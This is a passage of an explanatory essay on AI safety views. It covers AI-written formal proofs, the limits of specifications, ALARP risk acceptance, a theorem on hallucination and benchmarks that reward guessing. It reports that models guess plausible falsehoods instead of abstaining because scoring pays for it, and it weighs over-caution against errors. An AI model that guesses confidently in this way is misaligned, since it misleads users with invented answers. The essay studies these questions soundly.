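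ARIA also dropped a planned funding round for AI that controls physical systems, and made cybersecurity the programme's main application. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the programme is now spending £22 million on eight projects that test whether AI can help prove the security of software and hardware in everyday use. Their goals include containing AI agents and protecting the code on millions of Android devices. Existing projects on physical systems will run to their scheduled end, and the whole programme is due to finish in late 2027.

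ARIA attributes both changes to the speed of AI progress, not to a finding that guarantees are impossible. Ammann sees cybersecurity as an urgent problem on which formal methods can make quick progress. But software is the area where world models are easiest to write. A full test of the guarantee view would require a capable AI system to control something physical under a specification that protects people, and ARIA has reduced its investment in such tests.

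### The falling cost of proof

A long-standing practical objection is that formal proof takes too much work. In 2024 Dalrymple and colleagues accepted that proving even fairly simple properties of software required a lot of highly specialised labour, but they expected AI to take over much of it, as it now has in mathematics.

Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had been leading an effort since 2024 to write a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that he had a five-year grant for the work. In August 2026, dozens of agents running Anthropic's model Claude completed the proof in 11 days, writing 13 million lines in Lean, a language whose software checks every step of a proof. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* reports that the agents' early attempts failed because they lost track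 of the project, and that they succeeded after moving to a platform that recorded which statements depended on which.

Later that year, Axiom Math proved the classification of finite simple groups in Lean. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. According to *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), Axiom's staff directed dozens of agents for 24 days to produce about 43 million lines of Lean. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that the work exposed a flaw in a published argument for one component theorem, so they had to prove it another way.

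Both were large projects at AI companies, but smaller ones have become affordable. Anthropic's researchers needed only three days and three personal subscriptions to formalise Vinogradov's theorem, a classic result about sums of three primes.

Evidence on software is more mixed. In *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, Yao (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 423 specifications and asked it to write programs with proofs that they were correct. The model succeeded on 95% of the tasks when allowed up to 50 attempts and revisions on each. Yao concludes that researchers now need harder tasks drawn from modern code, and notes that verified software is still rare in commercial use.

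Proofs about a complete real system have taken longer. In April 2024, the company Proofcraft finished proving that the seL4 kernel's code for 64-bit ARM processors meets its specification. A proof that programs cannot alter data without permission followed in April 2025. In August 2026, Proofcraft (2026) announced the last of the main security proofs, which shows that programs cannot learn information without permission. These dates do not show how much labour each proof needed or how much of it AI could have saved.

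The objection that verification costs too much is therefore much weaker than in 2024, at least for mathematics and conventional software. Developers can no longer assume that verifying a small, security-critical program would take experts years. Large neural networks are a separate problem, because the properties people want from them are often hard to state and the calculations can be enormous.

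### Why cheap proofs do not supply correct specifications

Fermat's Last Theorem was an unusually good candidate for automation because everyone already agreed on its statement. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* notes that humans wrote only one line of Lean, the statement of the theorem. A separate program confirmed that this line matched the statement in Mathlib, the standard library of formal mathematics. The agents wrote thousands of intermediate statements, and some they proposed were false. These false statements did not threaten the result, because a sound checker accepts no proof of a false statement.

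Software rarely comes with a trusted statement of what it should do. Suppose a developer asks an AI system for a program that sorts a list of names, and the specification requires only that the output be in alphabetical order. It is easy to prove that a program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, because the developer forgot to require that the output contain the same names as the input. Similarly, the water controller could respect both limits while switching the pump on and off every minute until it broke, because the specification does not cover wear.

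A user would notice a mistake in a sorting program's specification at once, but a missing security requirement may stay hidden until an attacker finds it. ARIA (2026), in its call for cybersecurity projects, describes formal methods as proof that a system's behaviour is "confined to its specification", so the proof would not reveal a flaw in the specification. Ammann expects people to spend more of their effort on this problem as AI takes over the proving, because trust then "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions".

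Those assumptions include the proof checker. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes how the security company got the proof checker Lean to accept a bogus proof a few lines long. Lean can evaluate an expression by its ordinary rules or by running faster compiled code. When one text-handling function was given an extremely large position in the text, the ordinary rules returned an empty string and the compiled code returned the whole text. Together, the two results implied that an empty string equals a non-empty one, a contradiction from which any statement can be proved.

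The false proof used an option that relies on Lean's compiler as well as its core checker, and the core checker was not at fault. Lean listed this reliance as an extra assumption of the proof, and its developers fixed the problem within five days. Anthropic's proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms, so it could not have exploited this bug, and a second, independent checker also accepted it. A buyer of verified software should therefore ask for the list of assumptions as well as the proof. The buyer also needs evidence that the proof applies to the version supplied, not an earlier one.

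AI may also make specifications easier to write. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that models could propose specifications, criticise them and find cases in which two candidates disagree. A model could have found, for example, that the sorting specification allows an empty list. People would still have to make some decisions. A model can calculate how often a town would run short of water with each size of pump, but the town has to decide how often is acceptable and how much it will pay for a bigger pump.

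## The view that leftover risk is acceptable only on conditions

Supporters of the conditional view agree that some failures of AI systems will persist, but they deny that this makes the failures acceptable. They hold that whoever wants to use a system must show that the remaining risk meets certain conditions, and that the system should otherwise stay out of use. How much risk to accept is a judgement that no proof can settle, as it is when a town decides how many water shortages to put up with.

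In *Acceptable Misalignment*, Van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026) apply this view to robots that keep learning new skills after people start using them. Such a robot is misaligned when its goals or actions conflict with human values.

### Why misalignment would persist

One way to fully align a robot would be to build one that makes its own moral choices. Nobody knows how to do this, and van Lier and colleagues cite an argument that it would require something like artificial consciousness. Even if it worked, the robot's values might differ from those of the people around it.

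The alternative is to give the robot a set of values to follow, which raises four difficulties. Somebody has to choose the values and cannot consult everyone. A short list leaves much open to interpretation, while a long one may contain conflicts. Values also change over time, and developers may be unable to encode them with all their exceptions and background assumptions. Van Lier and colleagues conclude that full alignment is impossible in theory and in practice.

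These difficulties make perfect alignment very unlikely, but they are not a proof like the diagonal argument. Some of them come from disagreement between people. If a patient wants a care robot to keep quiet about a missed dose and the patient's daughter wants it to tell her, the robot will go against somebody's values however well it works. A narrower requirement, such as never pressing on a person with more than a set force, largely avoids such disagreements. The argument therefore gives no reason to expect every kind of failure to persist.

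Van Lier and colleagues also object to aiming only for the closest possible alignment, because the best available methods might still produce a robot that behaves unacceptably. They compare the problem to building a playground. The builders cannot stop children from falling, but they can limit the height of a fall and soften the ground. Parents would still want to know how often children fall, which equipment causes serious injuries and whether further precautions would have been reasonable.

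### Limited, justified and open to revision

According to van Lier and colleagues, the risk that remains is acceptable only if it is limited, justified and open to revision.

A risk is limited when there are credible bounds on the harm. The bounds depend on the harm's likelihood and severity, how many people face the risk, how vulnerable they are, whether the damage is reversible and whether small harms could add up. A robot that often drops cushions may be tolerable because each drop does little harm. Van Lier and colleagues add that a low probability does not make a catastrophic harm acceptable. This more plausibly means that a low probability is not enough by itself, since a literal reading would rule out passenger aircraft and chemical plants.

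They use the philosopher Behnam Taebi's distinction between social acceptance and ethical acceptability to explain when a risk is justified. A company, a market or a majority may accept a technology because people lack information or have no realistic alternative. For example, warehouse workers may accept the risk of working beside a robot because they need the wages. Whether that risk is ethically acceptable also depends on who bears it, who had the power to accept it and who can obtain protection or compensation. Similarly, a chatbot's popularity shows that people accept its errors, but they may not know how often it makes them.

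The assessment also has to stay open to revision because circumstances change. For example, as the climate warms, some playground equipment now gets hot enough to burn children, which its designers may not have considered. Van Lier and colleagues propose introducing robots in stages, starting in organisations such as museums and hospitals and moving into private homes only later, so that people could change or stop the trial at each stage.

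### Who decides, and how much is enough

Van Lier and colleagues would leave the decision for each setting to a group that includes specialists in the field, regulators, social scientists, ethicists and other stakeholders. The group would list the possible incidents, judge how likely and severe each one is, and then approve the robot, reject it or ask for changes.

Relying on a panel's consent does not fit easily with the distinction between accepted and acceptable risk. If a majority's consent cannot make a risk acceptable, it is hard to see why a panel's would, unless the panel is better informed or gives the people at risk a real say. The panel would also rely on documents from the developer, who has an interest in approval. Van Lier and colleagues leave open who would oversee the process and whether it suits systems without robot bodies, such as those based on language models.

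The standard of risk reduction is vague too. Van Lier and colleagues want developers to reduce risks "as far as reasonably possible", but two honest panels could disagree about whether that includes a safeguard costing £1 million. To settle the disagreement, they would need a rule for comparing the cost of a safeguard with the harm it prevents. The standard still improves on maximising alignment, mainly because decision-makers must also justify their choice publicly, so others can challenge it.

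*Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (2023) recommends borrowing such a rule from safety engineering. It argues that a duty to reduce risks "as far as possible" would depend on a vaguely defined state of the art, whereas courts have long experience deciding what is reasonable. It prefers the standard "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), with public input on what that means for AI.

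### A rule from the coal mines

The legal test behind ALARP comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 decision of the English Court of Appeal. A miner named Edwards died when part of a mine road gave way. According to *Case Law* (2011), a post on a revision blog for safety students, that section had no timber supports, though others did. The Coal Board argued that supporting every road would cost too much for the risk involved.

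The Coal Mines Act 1911 required mine owners to secure the roof and sides of every such road. As CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board [1949] 1 All ER 743 (CA)* (2017) explains, an owner could escape liability only by proving that it was not "reasonably practicable" to prevent the breach. Lord Justice Asquith said that the owner had to weigh the risk against the money, time or trouble needed to avert it. The owner had a defence only if there was a "gross disproportion" between the two, meaning that the risk was insignificant compared with the sacrifice.

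The Board had pointed to the cost of supporting all its roads, but the judge asked about the section that collapsed. An AI developer could make a similar mistake. Eliminating every wrong answer may well be impossibly expensive, but that does not show that any particular safeguard costs too much.

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, now applies the test to duties under a 1974 law. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* explains that employers must adopt a safety measure unless they can show that its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. For example, spending £1 million would be grossly disproportionate if it spared five workers bruised knees, but not if it prevented an explosion that could kill 150 people.

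Under ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), a measure counts as affordable if its cost is not grossly disproportionate to its benefit, whatever the employer's ability to pay. This helps to separate unaddressed risk from other residual risk.

Most decisions need no calculation, because HSE expects employers to follow established good practice. For a new technology, they should follow existing good practice as far as it applies and then compare the cost and benefit of any further measures. A safeguard does not become compulsory just because a few companies have adopted it. Accidents can still happen when an employer meets the ALARP standard, since only stopping an activity removes all of its risk.

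### Unacceptable, tolerable and broadly acceptable risk

Some risks are too high whatever it would cost to reduce them. HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) therefore divides risks into three bands and suggests boundaries for an individual's annual risk of death:

| Band | Annual risk of death | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public | The activity must stop or become safer, whatever its benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons |
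| Tolerable | Between the other two bands | The activity may continue if the risk is as low as reasonably practicable |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | HSE usually asks for nothing more, but employers must still take any reasonably practicable measure |

HSE distinguishes "tolerable" risks from "acceptable" ones. Society may tolerate a risk to gain some benefit if somebody is controlling it properly, even though not everyone would willingly take it. HSE also expects tolerable risks to be properly assessed and regularly reviewed. These requirements are much like the conditions of van Lier and colleagues, but HSE adds numerical limits and a cost test.

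The numbers are guidelines, and they cover only deaths. HSE notes that the upper limits rarely determine the outcome of a case, because most industries are much safer than the limits require. In construction, for example, the annual risk of death was about 1 in 21,000 in 1999–2000.

Averages can also hide an unfair distribution of risk. In the late 1990s, gas accidents killed about one person in 1.5 million each year in Great Britain, which is low enough to count as broadly acceptable. HSE still took action because some landlords were skipping simple safety checks to save money, which put their tenants at greater risk.

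### A worked example

Suppose a warehouse uses forklift trucks that an AI system steers. A separate sensor that stops a truck when somebody comes close would avert 0.02 deaths a year, or one death every 50 years, and would last for ten years. Suppose also that the regulator values each death averted at £2 million. The benefit of the sensor is

0.02 × 10 × £2 million = £400,000.

An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject the sensor if it cost more than this. Under ALARP, the company multiplies the benefit by a disproportion factor, which sets how far the cost may exceed the benefit before the difference counts as gross. UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a summary of HSE's approach, treats a measure as not worth doing only if its cost divided by its benefit is greater than this factor. With a factor of 3, the limit is

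3 × £400,000 = £1.2 million.

The company would therefore have to buy the sensor for £1 million, although that is two and a half times the benefit.

The inputs are open to dispute. HSE used a value of about £1 million per death averted in 2001, based on what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk. HSE has no formula for the disproportion factor and says the courts have given no authoritative guidance on it. Its nuclear inspectors start from a factor of up to 3 for workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. In the example, a factor of 10 would raise the limit to £4 million. HSE also discounts future benefits at an effective rate of 1.5% a year, which would lower the £1.2 million to about £1.1 million.

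HSE does not let a company rely on such a calculation alone, or use it to justify doing less than good practice requires. If warehouses normally fit these sensors, the company would have to fit them too or show that another measure works at least as well.

### Narrow systems and unknown probabilities

The calculation works best when a company can measure how often a system fails and what each failure costs. Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?*, tested an image model that looks for defects in X-rays of welds. On 246 test images, it passed two of 64 cracked welds as sound. They compared human inspection with a hybrid system, in which an inspector checks only the welds the model flags for a serious defect. The hybrid's expected cost was lower for a sound weld (£44, against £350 for human inspection) but higher for a cracked one (£3,441, against £1,350),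 because missed cracks can lead to expensive failures.

If the three types of defect are equally common, the hybrid is cheaper overall when more than about 84.5% of welds are sound. This calculation assumes that human inspectors never make mistakes, which favours the inspectors. Di Francesco and colleagues would stop testing the model once further tests cost more than they are worth. That is a weaker standard than HSE's, which requires further spending until the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

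*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that American aviation rules limit failures that would prevent a safe landing to one in a billion flight hours. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models rarely have comparable figures. They mostly rely on capability thresholds, which trigger safeguards when a model reaches a certain level of ability. These thresholds do not measure how likely harm is, and for some risks, such as people losing control of an AI system, there is no relevant historical record from which to estimate it.

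Under HSE's procedure, when the probability of serious harm is unknown but there is good reason to think it might occur, regulators can assume that it will and concentrate on the consequences. For example, they might treat a chemical suspected of causing cancer as if it did, and control it strictly. The same assumption would justify strict controls on an AI model that might help somebody make a biological weapon. But regulators could not tell from it when the controls were sufficient, because applying ALARP requires an estimate of how much each further measure reduces the risk.

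Developers could at least state what level of risk they would accept. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one developer a score of 4% for setting its risk tolerance, partly because the developer promises an "acceptable" level of risk without defining it. The developer says the science of risk assessment is still immature. According to the evaluation, the developer is operating with some level of tolerance anyway and should state it as a maximum probability and severity of harm. Outsiders could then challenge the limit, even if nobody could yet verify that the developer was meeting it.

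### Catastrophes

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) points out that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity would appear to be infinite. It suggests that ALARP eases the problem, because a company might still deploy the model once the cost of reducing the risk further became grossly disproportionate to the benefit. However, if the severity really is infinite, any safeguard that reduces the probability at all is worth any finite cost, so the company would never reach the point where ALARP allows it to stop adding safeguards.

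A finite value avoids this, but the answer then depends heavily on the probabilities. Suppose a safeguard lowers the chance of an event that kills all eight billion people by one in a million. It averts 8,000 deaths on average, so with the values from the forklift example the developer should spend up to £48 billion. If the reduction is only one in a billion, the limit is £48 million. Nobody can measure such small probabilities reliably, and a value based on small risks to individuals may not apply to the death of everyone.

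An upper limit on risk would be more useful here, because it applies regardless of an activity's benefits or the cost of safeguards. For a single major industrial site, HSE considers an accident that kills 50 or more people intolerable if it is estimated to happen more than once in 5,000 years. HSE warns against applying this figure directly to very different hazards. A regulator would presumably set a far stricter limit for a global catastrophe, and would still need a way to estimate whether a developer was meeting it.

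### Harm to outsiders

Many of the people an AI system could harm have never used it or agreed to its use. ALARP takes such people into account. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* notes that the 1974 law covers risks to "others" as well as employees. HSE's upper limit on risk is also ten times stricter for the public than for workers.

HSE normally expects companies to consider only risks that they can control and that arise from reasonably foreseeable events and behaviour. Developers would still have to take reasonable precautions against criminal misuse of their models, even if they argued that what criminals do is outside their control. They know that criminals misuse AI models, and they can make some kinds of misuse harder.

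Limiting each company's risk also does not limit the total risk to the public. If ten companies each had a 1 in 5,000 annual risk of causing a major accident, the public would face an annual risk of about 1 in 500. Ziosi and colleagues describe a related problem with marginal risk, the risk a model adds to some baseline. Developers often choose competitors' models or their own previous model as the baseline, so each release can seem to add little while the total keeps rising. In American aviation, the regulator sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents for every company, whereas AI developers mostly set their own thresholds.

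## Hallucination: what is proved unavoidable and what is a design choice

Hallucination is a good first test of the three views because there is a proof that some language models must hallucinate at a certain rate, and measurements of how much the rate varies between models in use. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) define a hallucination as a plausible falsehood. They asked an open model for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

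Developers usually build a language model in two stages. In pretraining, a base model learns to predict text from a huge collection. In post-training, developers turn the base model into an assistant, partly by rewarding the answers they prefer. Kalai and colleagues prove a theorem about base models and offer a separate, incentive-based explanation of why hallucinations persist after post-training.

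### Generating statements and judging them

The theorem links the task of generating statements to the task of judging whether a given statement is valid, which Kalai and colleagues call the "Is-It-Valid" problem. They set it up in three steps:

1. Take a finite set of plausible statements and divide it into valid statements *V* and errors *E*. Assume that the training text contains only valid statements.
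2. Make a test in which half of the statements come from the same source as the training text and the other half are errors picked at random.
3. Use the language model as the judge. A language model gives every statement a probability of being generated. The judge accepts a statement if this probability is above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of errors, and otherwise rejects it.

The probability that the model generates an error then satisfies

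$$\mathrm{err}\;\ge\;2\cdot\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta$$

Here err_iiv is the share of the test that the judge gets wrong. The ratio |*V*|/|*E*| is small when there are many more wrong answers than right ones, as with birthdays, where each person has one correct date and 364 incorrect ones. The last term, δ, measures calibration as the difference between how often the model generates a statement that the judge accepts and how often such statements occur in the source of the training text.

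The judge can make two kinds of mistake, and both imply that the model generates errors. If the judge accepts an error, the model gives that error a probability above 1/|*E*| and will sometimes generate it. If the judge rejects valid statements that make up 20% of the source, and δ is zero, the model also generates rejected statements 20% of the time. Few of these can be valid, because each has a probability of at most 1/|*E*|, which limits the valid ones to a total of |*V*|/|*E*|. The rest must be errors. The factor of 2 appears because each kind of mistake can occur in only half of the test.

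Suppose, for example, that the source mentions the birthdays of 1,000 people equally often. A model has learned 800 of them and treats all 365 dates as equally likely for the other 200 people. The judge accepts the 800 statements that the model has learned and rejects everything else. Its only mistakes are the 200 valid statements it rejects, which make up 20% of the valid half of the test, so err_iiv is 10%. The ratio |*V*|/|*E*| is 1,000/364,000, or about 0.3%. The model talks about the 800 people 80% of the time, just as the source does, so δ is zero. The bound is

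2 × 10% − 0.3% − 0 = 19.7%.

The model's actual error rate is 20% × 364/365, or about 19.9%, so the bound is nearly exact here.

The theorem matters in practice only if base models have a small δ. Kalai and colleagues argue that they do, because pretraining rewards a model for giving high probability to real text. If a model generated the accepted statements too often or too rarely, scaling their probabilities down or up would improve its score, so δ should be small in a well-trained model. They also cite OpenAI's results for GPT-4, whose confidence on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy closely after pretraining and less closely after post-training.

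### Facts that appear only once

Developers cannot easily count the birthdays that a model had no chance to learn, but they can make an estimate with a method that goes back to Alan Turing. Kalai and Vempala first applied it to hallucination in 2024. Suppose that 20% of the birthday statements in the training text are about people whose birthdays appear nowhere else in it. Removing one statement at random would then have a 20% chance of removing that person's birthday from the text entirely. A new statement from the same source has about the same chance of being about someone whose birthday the model has never seen. Because birthdays follow no pattern, the model can only guess the ones it has not seen.

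Kalai and colleagues therefore expect a base model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts if 20% of them appear exactly once in its training data. This error rate is an average over all birthday facts, weighted by how often they come up. The birthdays the model saw once are not necessarily the ones it gets wrong, since it may have memorized them. Nor does the rate imply many errors about Albert Einstein, whose birthday appears in many places.

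The full theorem has correction terms that matter for small datasets. With *N* training examples and a singleton rate sr, which is the share of examples whose fact appears only once, the following holds with at least 99% probability:

$$\mathrm{err}\;\ge\;\mathrm{sr}-\frac{2}{\min_c|E_c|}-\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N}-\delta$$

Here |*E*_c| is the number of wrong answers to question *c*, which is 364 for a birthday. If the singleton rate is 20% and δ is zero, the bound is 18.0% for 100 million examples but only 7.7% for a million. For 10,000 examples it is negative, so it rules nothing out. Kalai and colleagues also prove that, with 100 million examples, some training method produces a calibrated model with an error rate of at most about 20.1%. For facts without a pattern, a calibrated model trained on that much text can therefore do little better than the singleton rate, but it can do much worse.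 For example, a model that treats all statements as equally likely also has a δ of zero, yet almost all the birthdays it generates are wrong.

The two versions of the theorem define "fact" differently. As *Innovation* (2026) explains, the 2024 version counts a statement as a fact if the source of the training text contains it. Under this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would count as hallucinating whenever it said something not in Wikipedia, even if it was true. The 2025 version allows any division into valid statements and errors, so it can cover actual falsehoods. It still assumes that the training text contains no mistakes, and Kalai and colleagues expect the mistakes in real text to raise the error rate further.

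Models can also make errors when no facts are missing. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, a model from the same company that reasons before it answers, spelled out the word and correctly counted one. The question contained all the information needed to answer it, so a better model could avoid this error without learning any new facts.

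### What the theorem leaves open

A base model has to imitate its training text, so it makes statements about the 200 unfamiliar people as often as the text does. A finished assistant doesn't have to match the text in this way. If the model in the example said "I don't know" whenever one of those 200 people came up, it would make no errors. But it would no longer match its training text, because it would generate accepted statements 100% of the time instead of 80%. δ would then be 20%, which puts the bound just below zero.

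Kalai and colleagues write that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. As an example of a system that never hallucinates, they describe a program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does arithmetic with a calculator, and responds "I don't know" to everything else. Vempala (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk about the paper, added that post-training could in principle reduce hallucinations to zero.

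The theorem supports the inherent-failure view more strongly than the diagonal argument does in one respect, because it gives a minimum error rate rather than just showing that some errors exist. But that minimum is irreducible only if the training text is fixed and the model has to answer. It no longer applies if the model can abstain or look up the birthday.

Much of the coverage left out this condition. Illinois Tech's library guide *Hallucinations are inherent to AI* cites the paper alongside a Computerworld headline, "OpenAI Admits AI Hallucinations Are Mathematically Inevitable, Not Just Engineering Flaws", and tells students that "we now know" hallucinations are inevitable. Live Science's *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow* also reports that the paper shows them to be mathematically inevitable. But OpenAI's own summary of the paper, *Why language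 models hallucinate* (2025), lists the inevitability of hallucinations among common misconceptions and says that models can abstain.

The summary may have added to the confusion, because it also says that accuracy will never reach 100%. Some questions are unanswerable, for instance because the information is unavailable, and a model that declines them loses accuracy but does not hallucinate. The library's advice to check facts is still sound, since current models do hallucinate.

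### Why guessing pays

Post-training could teach models to abstain, but Kalai and colleagues argue that models still guess because of the tests developers use to compare them. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine mark answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gives partial credit, but may still score "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

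Suppose a model's best answer has probability *q* of being right. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns zero, guessing earns *q* points on average and abstaining earns nothing. Guessing therefore pays at any confidence above zero, including a random guess at a birthday, which is right once in 365 times. If a wrong answer costs *k* points, guessing pays only when

$$q-k(1-q)>0,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad q>\frac{k}{1+k}$$

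| Points lost for a wrong answer | Guessing pays above a confidence of |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

Suppose a model can reliably answer 60 of the 100 questions on a test and has a 20% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If wrong answers carry no penalty, it scores 68 on average by guessing and 60 by abstaining. If each wrong answer loses one point, guessing scores 60 + 8 − 32 = 36 on average, while abstaining still scores 60.

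Kalai and colleagues propose giving each question a stated confidence target *t*, with a penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*) for a wrong answer. (They print a penalty of 2 for a target of 75%, but their formula gives 3.) A model could then do well at every target by becoming more cautious as the penalty rises, and outsiders could check whether it does. They want the most popular benchmarks to adopt this rule because they think a few extra hallucination tests would have little influence while the main rankings still rewarded guessing.

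The arithmetic is correct, but it does not prove that test scores are the main reason models guess. Vempala describes the work as entirely theoretical, and the paper contains no experiment that trains the same model under two scoring rules. Three of its four authors worked at OpenAI, and it is convenient for a developer to blame public benchmarks. Developers choose their own training rewards and could penalize wrong answers whether or not the benchmarks do.

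### How often current models guess

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) at Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, introduced *AA-Omniscience*, a benchmark that penalizes wrong answers. The original version has 6,000 short factual questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Models cannot use search or other tools. The instructions tell them to answer only if they are confident and say that abstaining is better than being wrong. Another model marks each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted.

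The benchmark's "hallucination rate" is

$$\frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect}+\text{partially correct}+\text{not attempted}}$$

The hallucination rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it does not give a fully correct one. A model that gets 70 of 100 questions right, gets 15 wrong and declines 15 has a hallucination rate of 50%, although it is wrong on only 15% of the questions. Jackson and colleagues chose questions that are hard for current models, so the results do not show how often people encounter hallucinations in everyday use.

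Artificial Analysis reported widely different rates for leading models in autumn 2026. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. In mid-November, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 answered more questions correctly than Astra, so a model can answer many questions correctly and still guess often.

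The range may extend above 59%. Claude Fable 5.1, the previous version of Anthropic's model, got 68% of the questions right and had a net score of 46. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, so the model answered about 22% of the questions incorrectly. That implies a hallucination rate of roughly 69%, because it gave a wrong answer to about 22 of every 32 questions it did not get right.

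Hallucination rates can also change quickly from one model to the next. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that OpenAI's rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose four percentage points. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports a fall of 38 percentage points between two Google models. Artificial Analysis removed the easiest questions from the benchmark in October, so the later figure of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra is not evidence that OpenAI's models have got worse.

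These differences are strong evidence that developers could have prevented much of the guessing. Every model received the same instruction to abstain when unsure, and the theorem sets no minimum for a model that may abstain. GPT-5.6 Sol's 92% rate was not mathematically necessary, since its successor guessed much less without giving up correct answers.

Scoring has also begun to change. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on this benchmark makes up 10% of the company's main ranking, and avoiding hallucination makes up another 5%. If a model that gets 60 of 100 questions right and declines the rest guessed on one more, it would gain 0.1 points overall if right and lose 0.125 if wrong. Guessing would therefore raise its expected score only if it had more than about a 56% chance of being right. Artificial Analysis' *Decision Index v2.1*, a separate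 ranking, includes multiple-choice questions with an option to decline.

### What abstaining costs

A model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of zero. Its net score, also zero, would have placed it fourth among the 36 models Jackson and colleagues tested in 2025. A low hallucination rate therefore means little without the number of correct answers.

The table compares two pairs of models. OpenAI published the figures for the first pair, which come from its factual benchmark SimpleQA. The figures for the second pair are calculated from scores published by Artificial Analysis and may not add up to exactly 100 because of rounding.

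| Per 100 questions | Correct | Wrong | Declined or partially correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini (SimpleQA) | 24 | 75 | 1 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini (SimpleQA) | 22 | 26 | 52 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (AA-Omniscience) | 68 | 22 | 10 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (AA-Omniscience) | 59 | 5 | 37 |

In the first pair, the more cautious model gave two fewer correct answers and 49 fewer wrong ones. A test that counted only correct answers would rank it lower. In the second pair, Gemini 4 Carbon gave nine fewer correct answers and 17 fewer wrong ones. It is the better choice if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a correct answer does good. The models in each pair differ in knowledge as well as caution, so neither comparison shows how many correct answers a model loses by abstaining. Measuring that would require testing one model at several levels of caution.

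Many users may not accept a model this cautious. Live Science suggests that the problem may be unfixable "at least as far as consumers are concerned", and Gemini 4 Carbon did leave more than a third of these difficult questions without a full answer. However, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports that the model reached first place in the company's overall ranking in late October, so caution is compatible with high capability. Google had released it only to selected users at that point, so the ranking is little evidence of what the public would tolerate.

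A model also has options between a confident answer and a refusal. It can search for the answer, ask what the user meant, or reply "sometime in autumn" instead of inventing a date. In a long answer, it can leave out the details it is least sure of. If a biography contains 20 claims and each has an independent 98% chance of being right, there is about a 67% chance that all of them are right. Removing a few doubtful claims would help more than refusing to write the biography. Search does not solve the whole problem, because a test that doesn't penalize wrong answers still rewards guessing when the search finds nothing.

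Abstention works only if a model can detect gaps in its knowledge, which is a difficulty for supporters of the guarantee view. The database program can do this because its list of questions is fixed, but a chatbot has to estimate its confidence, and instructions alone are clearly not enough. OpenAI argues that detecting a gap can be easier than filling it. A small model with no knowledge of Māori can simply decline to answer a question in Māori, though a model with a little knowledge has to estimate whether it has enough. Conformal methods, which set a confidence threshold from a sample of checked answers, can limit the average error rate under certain assumptions, but they do not guarantee that any particular answer is right.

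On the conditional view, whether a rate of guessing is justified depends on the use. Someone writing a pub quiz, who will check the answers anyway, may want the model's best guess at 50% confidence. A pharmacist asking about a dose may prefer no answer unless the model is at least 99% confident, which corresponds to a penalty of 99 points for a mistake. A developer could serve both by letting customers set the confidence threshold and publishing how many answers are correct, wrong and withheld at each setting.

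## Proving properties of neural networks

A test can show how often a model guesses, but only on the questions in the test. For some neural networks, a verifier can prove that every input in a region gives an acceptable output. The region may contain infinitely many inputs, so instead of trying each one, the verifier calculates limits that the output cannot cross anywhere in the region.

The specification then has two parts: a region of inputs and a condition on the output. For an image classifier, the region might be every picture whose pixel values differ from those of a given photograph by at most 1/255 of the full brightness range. The condition might be that the classifier gives all of these pictures the same label as the photograph.

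### A network small enough to check by hand

Neural networks combine weighted sums with simple non-linear functions. A common one is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative numbers with zero. Consider a network with two inputs and two ReLUs:

$$y=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2),\qquad 0.9\le x_1,x_2\le 1.1$$

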